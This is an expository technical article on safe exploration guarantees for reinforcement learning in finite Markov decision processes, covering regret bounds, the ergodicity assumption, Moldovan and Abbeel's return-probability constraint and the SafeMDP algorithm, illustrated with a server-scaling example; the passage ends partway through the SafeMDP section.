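# Safe exploration guarantees for reinforcement learning agents in finite Markov decision processes

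## Finite decision processes, exploration and four kinds of safety guarantee

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its surroundings and picks an action, then receives a numerical reward, and the state changes. Nobody tells the agent which actions are correct, so it has to find out which ones lead to high rewards by trying actions whose results it does not know, a process called exploration.

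Some actions do lasting damage. A robot helicopter that attempts a steep turn too early crashes, and a program that manages servers can delete the only copy of a file. Safe exploration is the study of how an agent can keep learning while keeping such harm within a stated limit. Many of its methods are practical recipes that do well in tests, while others come with a mathematical proof. Much of the strongest theory concerns problems with a finite number of states and actions. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) write in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that methods for the finite setting have strong guarantees but scale poorly to problems whose states vary continuously.

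### States, actions and policies

The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) defines a finite MDP by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a probability distribution over starting states, a reward for each pair of state and action, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after a given action in a given state and together form the transition model. "Markov" refers to the simplifying assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It assigns to each state either one action or a probability for each action.

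For example, a web service might run between 1 and 8 worker processes, which are copies of a program that share the incoming requests. The state is the number of workers. Once an hour the agent chooses to add a worker, remove one or keep the same number. Adding at 8 or removing at 1 changes nothing. This gives 24 state-action pairs and 3⁸ = 6,561 policies that fix one action per state.

Unlike the other transitions, the one from 4 workers to 5 cannot be reversed. When the service adds the fifth worker, it migrates its data to a new layout that needs at least five workers, and destroys the old layout. From then on, "remove" has no effect at 5, so the agent can never return to 4.

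Eight states are enough only because of that last rule. If the service could shrink back to 4 workers after the migration, "4 workers" could mean either the old layout or the new one, and the same action could have different results in each. Whoever builds the model would have to notice that the layout matters and add it to the state, which would make 12 states, four before the migration and eight after it.

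Researchers compare policies by their value, which is the average return from a given starting state, where the return is the sum of rewards over a run. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t. If four workers earn a reward of 0.6 an hour, five earn 0.8, and the hour spent migrating from four to five earns nothing, then at γ = 0.9 staying at four for ever is worth 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6, while moving to five and staying there is worth 0.8 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 7.2, so migrating is better. At γ = 0.5 the values are 1.2 and 0.8, so staying is better. Neither calculation accounts for the risk of being unable to return to four workers, because both treat the rewards as known and constant.

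Kakade and Langford multiply the whole sum by 1 − γ, which puts values on the same scale as rewards. Discounting can also be interpreted as random stopping, where the process ends with probability 1 − γ after each step. Moldovan and Abbeel's safety definition, described below, depends on this interpretation.

Many problems come in episodes, which are runs of a fixed number of steps that all begin from the same starting state. In *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026), the learner picks a policy at the start of each episode, follows it to the end, and uses what it saw to pick the next. For the worker service, an episode could be a day of 24 hourly decisions. The restart is a large assumption, though. It holds on a test copy that engineers rebuild every night, where each day begins at 4 workers with the old layout, but not on the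 live service. Kakade and Langford likewise treat the ability to restart from chosen states as a much stronger assumption than having only "irreversible" experience, where the agent must follow one trajectory wherever it goes.

### Regret and confidence intervals

An agent that explores gives up reward while it learns. Regret is the reward the best allowed policy would have earned over the same period, minus the reward the agent earned. If the best policy averages 0.8 an hour and the agent collects 700 in its first 1,000 hours, its regret is 100. Researchers look for algorithms whose regret grows more slowly than time, for instance in proportion to the square root of the number of steps, because the average loss per step then shrinks towards zero.

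To keep regret low, an agent needs some measure of how far to trust its estimates. A confidence interval is a range, computed from data, that contains the true value with a chosen probability 1 − δ, where δ is the failure probability. Suppose the agent has averaged a reward of 0.55, on a scale from 0 to 1, over 100 hours at 3 workers. If the hours are independent, Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval of about ±0.14 at δ = 0.05.

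That interval covers one quantity, estimated once. A learning agent estimates 24 state-action pairs repeatedly, and each estimate can be wrong. Auer, Jaksch and Ortner, in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, therefore use wider intervals, so that all of them hold together with high probability. For rewards, the half-width is √(7 ln(2SAt/δ) / 2n), where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, t the steps taken so far and n the number of trials of the pair. With 8 states, 3 actions, 1,000 steps and 100 trials, this comes to ±0.69. If rewards range from 0 to 1, such an interval around 0.55 covers the whole scale. Halving the width takes roughly four times as many trials.

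Their optimistic algorithm, UCRL2, selects the MDP that offers the highest average reward among all those compatible with the intervals, and follows a near-optimal policy for it. The agent earns high reward if the optimism is justified, and otherwise gathers data that correct the error. Auer and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of UCRL2 after T steps is at most a constant times D·S·√(T·A·ln(T/δ)).

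### Why exploration theory assumes a way back

The factor D in that bound is the diameter of the MDP, which is the largest average number of steps needed to get from one state to another, using the fastest policy for each pair of states. Without the migration, the worker service has diameter 7, because going from 1 worker to 8 takes 7 steps. The diameter appears in the bound because one poor action can put the learner in a bad part of the MDP, and getting out may take about D steps. Auer and colleagues write that a finite diameter "seems necessary for interesting bounds" on regret.

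If the migration is restored, no policy leads from state 5 to state 4. That expected travel time is then infinite, so the diameter is infinite and the bound no longer limits anything. A single irreversible transition among 24 state-action pairs is enough to cause this.

The term "ergodic" has two meanings in this literature. Auer and colleagues call an MDP with finite diameter "communicating" and reserve "ergodic" for a stricter condition, under which every policy eventually reaches every state. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, use "ergodic" for the weaker property that any state can be reached from any other under some policy, or informally that "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". In work on safe exploration, "ergodicity assumption" usually refers to this weaker property. *Transfer in Reinforcement Learning via Regret Bounds for Learning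 Agents* (2022) explicitly makes the same assumption, that a learner can always recover after taking a wrong action once.

Moldovan and Abbeel complain that authors present ergodicity as a harmless technicality although it rarely holds in interesting practical problems. They point out that most physical systems would break before any reasonable amount of exploration had taken place. The complaint is fair, but theorists need ergodicity, or some assumption in its place, to prove any guarantee about learning by trial.

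*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) reduces the difficulty to a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever, the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell beforehand which is which. The worker service contains a copy of this problem. Suppose that four workers earn a steady 0.6 an hour, and that five or more earn either 0.8 or 0.1, depending on how well the new layout works. An optimistic agent migrates. If the layout works badly, the agent loses 0.5 an hour against the best policy and cannot stop the loss, which reaches 5,000 after 10,000 hours. An agent that never migrates loses 0.2 an hour if the layout would have worked well, or 2,000 over the same period. In both cases regret grows in proportion to time. More careful statistics would not help, because the agent can learn how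 well the layout works only by migrating, which is irreversible.

Plaut and colleagues find the recovery assumption in several forms. Some authors reset the agent periodically, and others assume a communicating MDP. A less obvious version redefines regret to compare the agent with the best it could have done from the states it actually reached. By that measure, an agent that enters Hell incurs no further regret, because every action there is equally good.

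### Four guarantees

An agent that cannot assume its mistakes are recoverable needs some limit on them. Researchers have defined that limit in many ways. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) catalogues seven common formulations for problems with a safety constraint alone. Four kinds of guarantee cover most of what theorists have proved about finite problems.

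The threshold guarantee is about which states the agent visits. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) assign each state s a safety quantity r(s), which the agent does not know in advance but can measure with noise, and set a limit h. The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, r(s) ≥ h for every state on the agent's path. For the worker service, r could be the percentage of memory left free and h could be 20.

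The agent must judge whether a state is safe before entering it, so it needs much prior information. Turchetta and colleagues assume a known, deterministic transition model and a safe seed, a set of states known to be safe at the outset. They also assume a Lipschitz constant L, which bounds how fast r can change between neighbouring states, and a bound on the overall irregularity of r.

In Moldovan and Abbeel's return guarantee, the agent starts at a home state and follows an outbound policy until a recall time T, when it switches to a return policy. The outbound policy is safe at return level p if some return policy then brings the agent home with probability at least p. Moldovan and Abbeel write δ for p, which can be confusing because δ is a probability of failure in the other guarantees.

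The probability p averages over the random transitions, the recall time, and the agent's uncertainty about which MDP it is in. That uncertainty is described by a belief, a probability distribution over possible MDPs, which someone has to supply before exploration starts. Moldovan and Abbeel treat the recall time as random, consistent with interpreting γ as setting the chance of stopping.

Under the expected-cost guarantee, each pair of state and action has a cost as well as a reward, and the total cost of an episode has a cap τ. Zuo and Stradi require that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's policy in every episode has an expected total cost of at most τ. They also allow several kinds of cost, each with its own cap. The learner is given a baseline policy and an upper bound on that policy's expected cost, strictly below the cap, but it does not know the transition model or the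 costs.

The baseline margin d is the gap between the cap and the known upper bound on the baseline's cost. The Slater margin ρ is the largest gap between the cap and the cost of any policy. Suppose the cost is the number of hours in a day when the service drops requests, and the cap is 1. If a baseline that stays at 3 workers has a cost known to be at most 0.6, then d = 0.4. If the lowest cost any policy could achieve is 0.1, then ρ = 0.9. The learner knows d from the start but does not know ρ.

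The no-worse guarantee compares two policies instead of setting an absolute limit. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, state it for a learner that must compute a new policy from a fixed set of data collected by a baseline policy, without further trials. The requirement is P(V(new) ≥ V(baseline) − ζ) ≥ 1 − δ, where V(π) is the expected return of policy π in the true MDP, ζ is a tolerance and δ is the allowed probability of failure. They show that the learner can use an estimate of the baseline, made from the same data, in place of the baseline itself, but the guarantee then has a larger ζ and δ.

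| Guarantee | What it protects | Over what period | With what probability | What the agent must have beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | A measured safety quantity stays at or above h in each state visited | The whole run | At least 1 − δ | Transition model, safe seed, limit h, Lipschitz constant L and a bound on irregularity |
| Return | The ability to get back to the home state | Up to a recall time, which may be random | At least p, averaged over the belief, the transitions and the recall time | Home state and a prior belief over MDPs |
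| Expected-cost | The average total cost of an episode stays at or below τ | Every episode, including those spent learning | At least 1 − δ that the average is within the cap in all episodes; no limit on the cost of one particular episode | States, actions and episode length; cap τ; a baseline policy with a bound on its cost below τ; a restart after each episode |
| No-worse | Expected return, relative to the baseline | From the moment the new policy takes over | At least 1 − δ | Data from the baseline, and the baseline policy or an estimate of it |

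### How the guarantees come apart

A policy that has a 1% chance per episode of causing a loss of 50, and otherwise incurs no cost, has an expected cost of 0.5 per episode, well within a cap of 1. Over 200 episodes, the loss occurs at least once with probability 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. This does not violate the expected-cost guarantee, which does not rule out the loss. Vignola and colleagues, who prove a guarantee of this type for continuous problems, say explicitly that it does not keep every run within the cap.

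In the expected-cost guarantee, "with probability at least 1 − δ" means that δ bounds the chance that errors in the agent's estimates lead it to run a policy whose true average cost is above the cap. The 1% is the risk from running the policy even when the agent has estimated everything correctly, so reducing δ to one in a million does not change the 87%.

The same policy fails a threshold guarantee if the loss corresponds to a state below h and the chance of ever entering that state over 200 episodes must be at most 5%. That limit requires a chance of no more than about 1 in 3,900 per episode, and the policy's chance is 1 in 100.

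The migration also distinguishes the return guarantee from the other three. Suppose that 5 workers leave plenty of memory free, drop no requests and earn more than 4 workers do. A policy that adds a fifth worker and stays there then meets a threshold on free memory, meets any cap on dropped requests, and does better than a baseline that stays at 4. But it destroys the old layout, which violates the return guarantee. This is why Turchetta and colleagues do not rely on the threshold alone, and their algorithm also checks for a safe way back before each move.

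The return guarantee also misses some failures. An agent that drops to 1 worker at the busiest hour and turns away most of the traffic still satisfies it, because the agent can climb back to 4. The random recall time weakens the guarantee further. With γ = 0.9 the recall comes after nine steps on average. A policy that waits at 4 workers and arrives at 5 on step 22 will receive its recall before the crossing with probability 1 − 0.9²², about 90%, and so satisfies a return level of 0.9 even though it plans an irreversible step. With γ = 0.99 that probability is about 20%, and the same policy fails. Moldovan and Abbeel recompute the plan after every step, so in practice the agent does not follow one plan that far, but the example shows that the guarantee depends heavily on choosing γ to match how long the agent will actually run.

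The no-worse guarantee is only as good as the baseline and reward used in the comparison. If the baseline drops requests for three hours a day, a new policy that drops them for 2.9 hours passes, even if the operator wanted a lower cap. The comparison also omits any harm that the reward doesn't measure.

With a suitable cost, a limit on expected cost can also limit the probability of ever being unsafe. Let the cost be 1 for every step spent in an unsafe state and 0 otherwise. Wachi and colleagues use the union bound, which says that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities, to show that the probability of ever being unsafe in an episode is at most the expected number of unsafe steps. Capping that number at 0.05 therefore limits the probability of any unsafe step to 5%. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) obtains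 the same kind of limit with a different cost. For an episode of T + 1 steps, an unsafe step costs 1 − δ/(T + 1) and a safe one costs −δ/(T + 1). The total is the number of unsafe steps minus δ, so keeping its expectation at or below zero limits the probability of any unsafe step to δ. This limit holds exactly without discounting. With a discount factor γ below 1, the probability can exceed δ by a small amount that vanishes as γ approaches 1.

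A cap on the expected number of unsafe steps also limits the probability of ever being unsafe, but the converse does not hold. Suppose a policy has a 2% chance of entering an unsafe state and then staying there for all 24 steps of the episode. Its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.48, so it violates a cap of 0.05, although its chance of being unsafe is only 2%. An agent that enforces the cap can therefore be safer than it needs to be and lose some reward as a result.

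### Per step or whole run, during learning or afterwards

A safety guarantee can limit the chance of failure at each step or over the whole run. The theorem of Turchetta and colleagues covers the whole run with a single δ. In their experiments, which simulate a rover exploring Martian terrain, they instead fixed the confidence interval at √2 standard deviations either side of the estimate, which aims at safety in each iteration rather than jointly over all of them. They did this because a joint guarantee makes the agent very conservative, as each step beyond the known safe region uses up part of what they call the "probability budget" for failure. The difference is large over a long run. If each iteration had an independent 0.1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in the 525 iterations of their longest runs would be about 41%.

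Wachi and colleagues show that capping the total cost of every run, rather than the average over runs, is equivalent to requiring that each step cost no more than the remaining budget. If the worker service may drop requests in at most three hours a day and has already done so in two, it may do so in only one more. The agent has to include the remaining budget in its state, and because that budget can be 0, 1, 2 or 3 hours, the number of states grows from 8 to 32.

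The other distinction is between an agent that is safe while it learns and an agent that ends up with a safe policy. Most of the well-known methods for capping expected cost have no proof of safety during training. The survey by Wachi and colleagues lists whether each algorithm it covers has a proof of safety during training and whether it has one after convergence, when the policy has stopped changing. Among the listed methods that learn online under a cap on expected cumulative cost, only DOPE has a proof for the training period. Several have a proof for the final policy alone, and the widely used constrained policy optimisation algorithm has neither. Most methods proven safe during training impose a limit at every step.

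Learning from a fixed data set is trivially safe during training because the agent takes no actions in the real environment. The risks arise earlier, when the baseline policy collects the data, and later, when the new policy is deployed.

If the dynamics are reversible, an unsafe training period can be acceptable when it leads to a safe policy. Suppose an agent tries five workers on its third day of training and later converges on a policy that never goes above four. If it trains on a test copy that engineers rebuild every night, they lose one day to the experiment. If it trains on the live service, where the change cannot be undone, the policy it has learned applies to states that the service can no longer reach.

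## Safety as the ability to return to a starting state

Moldovan and Abbeel turn the recovery assumption behind most regret bounds into a constraint on how the agent may explore.

### The condition

Written out in full, the return guarantee holds for an outbound policy π_o, given a home state s₀, a belief β and a recall time T, if there is a return policy π_r such that

E_β[ Pr(the agent reaches s₀ | π_o until T, then π_r) ] ≥ p.

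Here E_β is the average over the belief. Because π_r is fixed before this average is taken, the same policy must do well on average across every MDP the agent might be in.

Moldovan and Abbeel do not require return to be certain, because most real systems have some tiny chance of an unlucky sequence that breaks them, and requiring certainty would rule out nearly every policy. Because the return probability is averaged over the possible MDPs, a value of 0.8 could mean that the return policy works 80% of the time in every MDP, or that it always works in 80% of them and never in the rest. The risk is the same for a single trip, but an agent that makes the trip ten times returns every time with a probability of about 11% in the first case and 80% in the second.

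The condition also has no time limit, so an agent that needs 10,000 hours to return still satisfies it. Moldovan and Abbeel mention a stricter version that requires return within a fixed number of steps. Their framework can also limit the probability of leaving a predefined safe set, require a minimum expected reward, or combine several such constraints.

### Why simpler definitions fail

*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) attributes to Hans and colleagues an alternative definition, in which people label each state as safe or unsafe and a safe agent never reaches an unsafe state. Moldovan and Abbeel construct a small MDP where this definition fails because whether a state or action is safe depends on what the agent does next. Two policies take the same first action and pass through the same intermediate state. One is safe at level 0.8, while the other then repeats an action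 that, with probability 1, eventually leads to a state with no exit.

A small change to the worker service creates the same problem. Let home be 3 workers, and suppose that each "keep" at 4 workers has a 2% chance of a traffic surge triggering the migration by itself. A plan that keeps 4 workers for five hours and then goes home succeeds with probability 0.98⁵, about 90.4%, while a six-hour plan succeeds with probability 88.6%. At a return level of 0.9, the five-hour plan is acceptable and the six-hour plan is not, so no single label on "4 workers" is right for both plans.

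The difficulty comes from random transitions. If every action had one certain result, it would either prevent the agent from returning or not, and the number of visits would not matter. Labels can therefore work when transitions are deterministic. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) extends the idea to random transitions with an operator that keeps only states from which the agent can return to a certified set. In a 2011 workshop version of their work, Moldovan and Abbeel themselves recommend explicit safe sets where an expert can write them down. For example, experienced pilots can specify ranges of pitch, roll and speed within which a helicopter would land safely if its controls shut down.

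A weaker condition would require only that each possible MDP have some return policy, not necessarily the same one. Moldovan and Abbeel reject this condition with an example of two equally likely MDPs in which the agent can go from a start state S to a state B. The way back runs through a state U in one MDP and a state L in the other. Each MDP has a return policy, but the agent at B does not know which one will work. Any single return policy takes the wrong route in one of the MDPs and leaves the agent stranded there, so the return probability is 0.5.

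Whether the agent can learn about its environment before it has to commit makes a large difference. *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (2023) studies a stricter problem, where one policy must reach a target with probability 1 in every possible environment. In its example, the agent has three guesses, each correct in only one environment, and two actions that reveal information about the environment. If it uses those actions first, it can be certain of reaching the target. Moldovan and Abbeel's agent gets some of this benefit because it updates its belief after every step, but a single evaluation of their condition does not account for what the agent might learn on the way back.

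The last shortcut is to average the possible transition models into one and plan with that. Suppose the operator of the worker service is unsure whether the migration really destroys the old layout. With probability 0.5, "remove" always works at 5 workers, and with probability 0.5 it never does. In the averaged model, "remove" works half the time, independently on each attempt, so ten attempts succeed with probability 99.9%, and an agent that keeps trying returns to the starting state with probability 1. The true probability is 0.5, however many times it tries, because the averaged model treats a fixed but unknown fact as a new random outcome on each attempt. Moldovan and Abbeel give a similar example, in which a policy is unsafe under the belief but safe under the average. They criticise earlier safe exploration methods for relying on a best estimate of the transitions and ignoring its uncertainty.

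### Why the exact condition is hard to enforce

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that their condition is NP-hard to enforce in general, so no known algorithm can enforce it in every case in polynomial time.

The proof uses 3SAT, a standard hard problem. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses, each offering three alternatives about true-or-false variables, such as "U₁ is true, or U₂ is false, or U₅ is true". The problem is to decide whether some assignment of truth values satisfies every clause. Moldovan and Abbeel encode the formula in the agent's route from a state S back to the home state D. For each clause, the agent must pass through one of three states, each representing one alternative, and it can leave that state only if the alternative holds. The agent does not know the truth values and considers every assignment equally likely.

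Suppose the outbound policy goes from D to S and waits there. It has some chance of a safe return if and only if at least one assignment satisfies the formula and so opens a complete road. An algorithm that could always decide whether this policy has a chance of safe return would therefore solve 3SAT.

Moldovan and Abbeel's theorem, as worded, concerns deciding whether any safe policy exists. That question is easy in their construction, since an agent that never leaves D is always safe. Their proof instead shows that checking even one given outbound policy is hard. This is just as serious an obstacle for a planner, which has to compare many outbound policies.

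The hardness arises because one unknown variable can control several transitions at once. Planning would be easier if each transition were uncertain independently of the others, but the model would be of little use for safe exploration, because an agent could learn about a dangerous action only by taking it. If, for example, the height of a square determines all the moves into and out of it, the agent can see the height from a neighboring square and decide not to enter.

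The same difficulty arises outside safety research. *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming* (2024) addresses the NP-hard problem of finding one policy that maximises the average return over a distribution of MDPs. Finding the best policy for getting back to the starting state is a problem of this kind, where the return is 1 if the agent gets back and 0 otherwise. Moldovan and Abbeel show that if the transition probabilities are known, this policy can be found with a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that can be solved efficiently.

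### One model with a penalty for uncertainty

Their way around the hardness is to plan with the averaged model after all, but to charge the agent for every transition about which it is uncertain. For state s and action a the charge is

σ(s,a) = Σ_s′ E_β[ min(0, P(s′|s,a) − P̄(s′|s,a)) ],

where P is the uncertain transition probability and P̄ its average under the belief. If the agent is sure of the transition, P equals P̄ and the charge is zero. Otherwise it is negative.

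Theorem 2 of the paper applies to any quantity whose expected total lies between 0 and 1 in every MDP the belief allows, such as a return probability. For any policy, the total in the averaged model, with σ added at each step, is a lower bound on the true average over the belief. An agent that keeps this bound above p also satisfies the original condition.

Moldovan and Abbeel begin the proof in their appendix by showing that planning in the averaged model gives exactly the right answer if the planner adds E_β[(P − P̄)·V(s′)], summed over next states, to each reward. V(s′) is the value of the next state in the same possible MDP. The added term measures whether a transition tends to be more likely in the MDPs where its next state has a higher value. Computing it exactly would require evaluating the policy in every possible MDP. But V always lies between 0 and 1, so the term is smallest when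 V is 1 wherever the transition is less likely than average and 0 wherever it is more likely. This leaves only the negative part of P − P̄, which gives σ.

The conference version of Moldovan and Abbeel's paper misprints "min" as "max" in the theorem, though the algorithm has "min". Because the deviations from an average sum to zero, "max" gives a number of the same size with the opposite sign, so the theorem as printed would give the agent a bonus for being uncertain. Their formula for the grid-world experiments confirms that "min" is correct, since it sets the penalty for a move that either always works or never works at −2 times the variance of P, which is negative. The longer version of the paper has "min" in both places.

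In the worker service example, let q be the agent's belief that "remove" always works at 5 workers, and 1 − q its belief that it never does. The variance of the success probability is q(1 − q), so the penalty for each attempt is 2q(1 − q). In the averaged model an attempt succeeds with probability q, so the agent needs 1/q attempts on average. The total penalty is therefore 2(1 − q), and the lower bound on the return probability is 1 − 2(1 − q) = 2q − 1. The true return probability is q, so the bound is too low by 1 − q.

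The bound therefore doubles the probability of failure. It is 0 at q = 0.5 and 0.98 at q = 0.99. The doubling occurs because the bound penalizes both possible outcomes of an attempt, moving to 4 and staying at 5, as if either could be the bad one. Arriving at 4 is always good, so only the agent's chance of being stuck at 5 should be penalized. With the exact correction, the penalty per attempt is q(1 − q) and the total is exactly q.

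These losses add up along a route. Suppose the way home has ten uncertain moves, each independently possible with probability 0.99. The true chance of getting home is 90.4%, but the bound is 80%. With fifty such moves, the true chance is about 60% and the bound is 0, so the planner would treat the route as offering no chance of getting home.

### The two-step algorithm

The planner first computes how safe each state is. It takes the averaged model, ends the process when the agent reaches home, and assigns a reward of 1 for arriving and the penalty σ for every step before that. Solving this ordinary MDP gives the best return policy and a value v(s) for each state s, a lower bound on the probability of getting home from s.

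The planner then chooses the outbound policy. It maximises the expected reward plus an exploration bonus, subject to

E[ Σ_t γ^t ( (1 − γ)·v(S_t) + γ·σ(S_t, A_t) ) ] ≥ p.

The recall comes at step t with probability (1 − γ)γ^t, so the first term is the average value of v at the moment of recall. The second term penalizes uncertainty on the outbound trip. Moldovan and Abbeel solve this problem as a linear program whose variables are the expected number of times the agent takes each action in each state.

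The return policy affects the constraint only through v, and raising v in any state never makes the constraint harder to satisfy. The planner can therefore find the best return policy first and then choose where to explore.

The second step works with any exploration method that uses a bonus, such as R-MAX, which adds the largest possible reward to every transition the agent does not yet know well. The linear program usually returns a policy that picks actions at random, and Moldovan and Abbeel found that an agent following it sometimes wandered aimlessly. Their agent therefore takes the action with the highest safety score among those the policy allows.

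After each step, the agent updates its belief and plans again. Here the algorithm differs from the definition because it resets s₀ to the agent's current state, so each new plan only needs to allow a return to that state. If every move is certain to be reversible, the difference does not matter, because the agent can retrace its route one move at a time. At lower return levels, the risks accumulate. An agent that makes ten separate moves, each with an independent 2% chance of closing the way back, can return to its original starting point with a probability of about 82%, even though every plan met a return level of 0.98. Turchetta and colleagues accordingly describe the method as giving a probabilistic guarantee at every time step.

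### Tests on grid worlds

Moldovan and Abbeel first tried the algorithm on small maps of squares with heights from 1 to 5. The agent can move to a neighbouring square if it is at most one level higher. It can descend any distance, so a drop of two levels or more may be irreversible. When it enters a square, it sees the heights of all the surrounding squares. It initially treats all heights as equally likely for each unseen square.

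An R-MAX agent without the return constraint, whose bonus depended on how many unseen squares a move would reveal, entered a low area and could not get out to see the rest of the map. The constrained agent uncovered the whole map. In another map, the constraint at first ruled out a move to the south-east because the agent had not yet found a return path. It allowed the same move after the agent had seen more of the terrain, whereas a fixed unsafe label on the square would have kept the agent out permanently.

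One map shows how the approximation can make the agent too cautious. The agent considers a move east, and the way back depends on one square it has not seen. One of the five possible heights of that square blocks the path, so the true return probability is 0.8. The formula above gives 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, so the algorithm makes the move only if the return level is 0.6 or lower. If the user sets the level to 0.75, the agent rejects the move even though it meets that requirement.

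They also generated random maps of 100 to 1,600 squares, with a varying share of the squares impassable. Adding the safety constraint increased the fraction of the map the agent uncovered. Plain exploration did worse because these maps were not ergodic, so its efficiency guarantees did not apply.

### The simulated Mars rover

The larger test used terrain data from a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. Moldovan and Abbeel divided it into 5,000 squares of 20 by 20 metres and allowed the rover to move only where the slope was between 45 degrees downhill and 5 degrees uphill. Those limits approximate the abilities of the Mars Science Laboratory rover, which stays upright on steep slopes but slips when climbing anything steeper than 5 degrees. Such a rover can easily drive into a crater that it cannot leave.

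The initial belief was a normal distribution for the height of each square, based on satellite measurements. As it travelled, the rover measured the heights around it, with more noise at greater distances. Moldovan and Abbeel scored each run of 15,000 steps by the reduction in entropy, a measure of the remaining uncertainty about the height map.

| Constraint | Entropy reduction | Planning time per step (seconds) |
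|---|---|---|
| Return level .98 | 7,680 | 5.86 ± 1.47 |
| Return level .90 | 12,660 | 10.94 ± 7.14 |
| Return level .70 | 35,975 | 4.57 ± 3.19 |
| Averaged model without the charge, level .98 | About as poor as no constraint | 2.55 ± 0.42 |
| None | 3,214 | 1.62 ± 0.26 |

The unconstrained rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater with little left to measure. The constrained rovers avoided such places and kept finding new ground. Those with lower return levels learned more, since they could cross passages that might turn out to be one-way. But a return level of 0 is the same as no constraint, so the amount learned must fall again somewhere below .70. Moldovan and Abbeel report one score per level on one map, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. The scores measure learning, so they do not show how often a rover could have returned.

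A return level of 1 was not possible on this terrain because a normal distribution always gives some probability to a slope that is too steep. The averaged model without the penalty did poorly because of the coin-toss problem. It treats an unknown slope as a new random draw on every attempt, so a planner using it assigns almost no risk to entering a crater.

Planning was slow but feasible for a rover. At the .90 level, 15,000 steps at about 11 seconds each come to roughly 46 hours of computation, compared with less than 7 hours without the constraint. Eleven seconds of planning per step is acceptable for a rover that takes several minutes to cross a square. Turchetta and colleagues object that solving a large linear program at every step is demanding even for small state spaces. Both judgments are reasonable, because the computation time is tolerable at 5,000 states but grows with every state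 added to the model.

### What the agent must already know

Unlike much of the work that followed, the method does not require a known transition model. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) describes it as the only earlier work to deal with learning in environments whose dynamics are both unknown and random. The paper also notes that the agent must know in advance a function that computes the transitions from observable features of the states. In the grid worlds, this function is the rule about climbing one level, which the agent knows even though it does not know the heights.

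Some later methods assume that the agent can return to a starting state instead of checking that it can. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (2025) assumes that a reset is feasible whenever a function of the system's state is nonnegative, and that the learner begins with a set of control inputs that allow a reset. It notes that whether a reset is feasible depends on the system. Batch chemical reactors, for example, often allow a reset only in the early phases, before irreversible reactions occur. For such a system, Moldovan and Abbeel's approach would treat the time at which the reset stops working as another uncertain quantity in the belief.

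How well the guarantee protects the agent then depends on how accurate that belief is. Suppose the operator of the worker service is 99% sure that the migration is reversible, and sets a return level of 0.98. The lower bound is 2 × 0.99 − 1 = 0.98, so the algorithm allows the agent to add the fifth worker. If the old layout is gone, the agent can never return to 4 workers, but the guarantee still holds because it applies to the probability of return averaged over the operator's belief.

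## Certifying states before visiting them when transitions are known

If the agent knows exactly where every action leads, it can check for a way home by searching for a route on a known map. This is much easier than averaging over a belief about possible MDPs, as Moldovan and Abbeel's planner does. Turchetta and colleagues build their SafeMDP algorithm on this simplification. The agent knows the transition function f(s, a), which gives the one state that follows each action, but not the safety quantity r(s), which must stay at or above the limit h.

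The agent can measure r only at its current state, and only with noise, so it has to judge a new state from measurements taken elsewhere. In the worker service, let r be the spare memory in gigabytes and h be 1 GB. The agent has been running 2 workers and must decide whether it may try 3.

### Predicting safety from measurements elsewhere

SafeMDP makes this prediction with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. The process treats the values of r at all the states as jointly normal, and a kernel function k(s, s′) sets the covariance between the values at s and s′. If the kernel gives nearby states a high covariance, a measurement at one state also narrows the range of likely values at its neighbours. After each measurement, the process gives every state a mean, which is the current estimate of r there, and a standard deviation.

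For a single measurement y at state s₁, with a prior mean of zero and noise variance σ², the estimate at another state s is

k(s, s₁)·y / (k(s₁, s₁) + σ²),

and its variance is k(s, s) − k(s, s₁)² / (k(s₁, s₁) + σ²). A state that has no covariance with s₁ keeps its prior mean and variance, because the measurement carries no information about it.

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a simulated Mars rover, using a Gaussian process to model the height of the terrain. The prior standard deviation is 10 m, the measurement noise is 0.075 m, and the correlation between heights has a length scale of 14.5 m. With these settings, one measurement leaves a standard deviation of about 0.89 m for the height of a square 1 m away, and 8.5 m for a square 14.5 m away. With measurements on two adjacent squares, the model can also extrapolate the slope, and the standard deviation for the next square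 in line falls to about 0.26 m.

From the mean and standard deviation, SafeMDP computes a confidence interval for each state at iteration t:

μ_{t−1}(s) ± √β_t · σ_{t−1}(s).

β_t controls how cautious the agent is. SafeMDP intersects each new interval with all earlier intervals for the same state, so the lower bound l_t(s) never falls and the upper bound u_t(s) never rises. A state that the agent has certified therefore stays certified.

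The second ingredient is the Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much r can change per unit of distance d between states. A state s passes the threshold test if some state s′ in the current safe set satisfies

l_t(s′) − L·d(s, s′) ≥ h.

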